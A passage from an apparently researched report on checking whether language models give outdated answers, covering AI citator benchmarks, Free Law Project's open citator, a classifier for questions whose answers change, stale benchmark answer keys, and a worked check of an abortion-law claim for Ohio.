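Demir and Canbaz gave four models 239 citations from later opinions and asked how each opinion treated the case it cited, first using five broad groups and then much finer labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad groups, with 79.1% correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the finer labels, with 67.7%. For comparison, always choosing the broad group "limited or distinguished" would be right on 156 of the 239 citations, or 65%, and always choosing the fine label "distinguished" would be right on 55%.

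Results on the rare, serious labels matter more. Gemini found 21 of the 30 cases in the "invalidated" group, which includes overruled and reversed cases. With the finer labels, GPT-5-mini found 13 of the 18 opinions that reported an earlier overruling, but only 2 of the 6 that overruled a case themselves. It found none of the 9 "questioned" cases and 4 of the 36 "criticized" ones. It also overused a label for conflicts between authorities, which was correct in 7 of about 24 uses.

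Some of these mistakes are harmless. One court described a precedent's results as inequitable and then declined to follow it. The model chose "criticized", the answer key had "not followed", and a lawyer could defend either. In another case, the court corrected a party's reading of a precedent, and the model wrongly took this as a limit on the precedent itself. Demir and Canbaz therefore also scored errors by their distance from the answer key on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated). Gemini's average error was 0.39. A weakness of the scale is that labeling an overruled case "criticized" counts as a one-point error, the same as confusing two mild labels.

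Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, is building an open citator. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes a first test on about 1,000 records, made up of 149 overruled Supreme Court decisions and a larger random sample of others. A program located each citation and passed the six sentences on either side to a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to find more than 90% of the overrulings with a good overall score. At least one in five of the overrulings it reported was false, a higher rate than some other models had.

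That share would be worse in practice, because overruled decisions were more common in the test, at 15 for every 100 others. A model that finds 90% of overrulings, and is right in 75% of its alarms at that ratio, wrongly flags 4.5% of the cases that were not overruled. If only 25 of 1,000 cases were overruled, close to the share that LexisNexis found in ordinary search results, the model would raise about 22 correct alarms and 44 false ones.

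The project has since put much of its effort into labels. Gao (2025) reported in *Citator Expert Annotation Project* that volunteers had worked through more than 7,600 citations in Supreme Court opinions by September 2025. At least two experts read each case, a third breaks ties, and citations they can't agree on go into an "ambiguous" category. This could become a better source of labels for probes than a commercial citator. In *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025), Free Law Project's director promised to launch the citator in 2026. The organization's home page did not yet list a citator among its tools in late November 2026, though Reitman, in *Volunteers Needed*, was recruiting people to prepare an unnamed new resource for launch.

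Vendors have made stronger claims. According to LawNext's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024), Paxton claimed 94% accuracy for a citator without human editors, on 2,400 examples of cases that courts had overturned or upheld. Demir and Canbaz describe the dataset as a yes-or-no task based on a single sentence, which is much easier than reading an opinion.

### Predicting which answers will change

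Searching for every answer is slow and exposes the model to outdated documents, so a system could search only when the answer is likely to change. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a small classifier, EG-E5, to separate "evergreen" questions, whose answers stay the same, from mutable ones. EG-E5 reads the question and doesn't use the hidden states of the model that will answer. The paper's dataset has 4,757 questions in seven languages, mostly from users of a chat assistant.

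EG-E5 had an average F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The best general models in the comparison scored about 0.87 when asked directly, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. The models' uncertainty was a much weaker guide to the correct labels, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.35. In the drift probe's results, uncertainty was also a poor indicator of change.

The classifier has trouble with superlatives such as "the biggest star in the sky" and with facts about people, which stop changing once the person dies. Its labels also cover only time, so they don't show that the answer to "May I record this call?" depends on location, even if the law never changes.

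Knowing that a question's answer can change over time does little to predict whether a particular answer is wrong. Pletenev and colleagues used EG-E5's score to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly on six question sets. They present the score as a strong signal because the best result on 16 of 18 measures used it, either alone or with an uncertainty measure. But the score alone had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. Whether an answer can change is more useful for deciding when to search. In a test of 400 questions, GPT-4o's decisions to search the web had a correlation of at least 0.66 with whether a question was evergreen (its answer doesn't change), and at most 0.36 with uncertainty.

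### Outdated answer keys

The answer keys researchers use for grading also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked the time-sensitive questions in five popular test sets against current sources. The share with an outdated answer ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ. One answer key from 2023 still gives China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

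The 64% figure for BoolQ is hard to accept as it stands, because the answers are only "yes" or "no" and two random lists of them would disagree about half the time. Some of the 64% probably comes from errors in the automated lookup, which reviewers judged to match its evidence about 90% of the time.

In 24% of cases on the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the reference answer was outdated. Pletenev and colleagues classed 18% of Natural Questions as mutable. If 24% of those have outdated answers, about 4% of the whole set is affected, which does limited damage to a test of general knowledge. The problem is larger for a probe that detects stale answers, because it would train on the mutable questions.

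An outdated key can reverse a probe's labels, so that "India" counts as an error and "China" as correct. Suppose a share a of the answers labeled stale are really current, and a share b of those labeled current are really stale. A perfect detector would then have a measured AUROC of

1 − (a + b)/2.

With both shares at 24%, this is 0.76, so a researcher could reject a perfect probe. Recording each answer's start and end dates and when it was last checked would help prevent that mistake.

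BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question. When Qwen2.5-7B read the passages, its answers agreed less with current facts and more with the old answer key. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to outdated passages. If they are right, this is an accidental version of the poisoning experiment.

### Checking one claim step by step

Suppose a person in Columbus asks a chatbot in 2024, "Can my state ban abortion before viability?" The chatbot drafts the answer, "No, because *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* forbids it." The conclusion is right for Ohio, but the reason is out of date. A checking procedure could work as follows.

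1. Extract the scope. The claim is that a state may not ban abortion before viability, the date is the day of asking, and the cited source is *Casey*. The words "my state" don't identify Ohio, so the system must take the location from the user's account or ask for it.
2. Estimate mutability. *Casey*'s rule lasted 30 years, and a classifier might well call it stable. For legal claims, it is safer to look up every one.
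3. Look up dated records for that jurisdiction. This takes two searches, one for later treatment of *Casey* and one for Ohio's own law. CourtListener can list the opinions that cite a case and filter them by court and date, according to Free Law Project's *CourtListener Librarian Guide*. The second search must also cover the state constitution, since voters changed it without any court decision.
4. Compare the dates. A rule applies at time t₀ if start ≤ t₀ < end. *Casey*'s rule fails this test because it ended on June 24, 2022. Ohio's amendment passes, because it took effect on December 7, 2023 and has no end date.
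5. Answer, qualify or ask. Here the system can answer that Ohio's constitution has protected abortion before viability since December 2023, and that the federal Constitution no longer does. If the records stop at an earlier date, it should state that date. If the location is missing and the answer depends on it, it should ask.

| Step | Could an internal signal help? | What researchers have tested |
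|---|---|---|
| Scope | Possibly, by revealing a country or state that the model has assumed | Which country chatbots assume, but not this step |
| Mutability | Yes: a mutability probe, or the drift probe as a trigger for a search | Classifiers and probes, mostly on general facts |
| Lookup | No, because the evidence is outside the model | Legal tools in 2024; citator models on small samples |
| Date comparison | Not needed, since ordinary code can do it | Large models switched correctly on 47 to 50 of 50 items when given the end date |
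| Answer, qualify or ask | Possibly, by revealing a conflict between the model's memory and the record | Conflicts with outdated documents, but not the choice among the three responses |

Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on one set of claims.

A missing document can make the third step fail, and the later steps won't catch the error. If the collection lacks *Dobbs*, *Casey* has no end date, so it passes the comparison. If the collection has *Dobbs* but lacks the Ohio amendment, the system will wrongly tell the person that Ohio may ban abortion before viability. This answer is worse than the unchecked draft, which had the right conclusion.

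Gaps like this are common. Demir and Canbaz's test set is missing 90 opinions that they couldn't retrieve from CourtListener, partly because the database couldn't resolve the format of some citations. Palin (2026), in *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*, explains that the project collects new decisions from court websites almost immediately, but their official page numbers come only with the printed volumes. The project is now scanning the volumes published since 2018.

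Comparing a model's answers with and without documents might reveal a gap. A model trained after 2022 has probably learned about *Dobbs*, so its answer without documents may differ from its answer with them. But the difference doesn't show which answer is right. In the medical test by Ahmed and colleagues, outdated documents changed 39 of Qwen2.5-7B's 51 correct answers to wrong ones, and current documents corrected 35 of its 36 wrong answers. A monitor that checked only for disagreement would flag both harmful and useful changes, so a disagreement is a reason to search again before trusting either answer.
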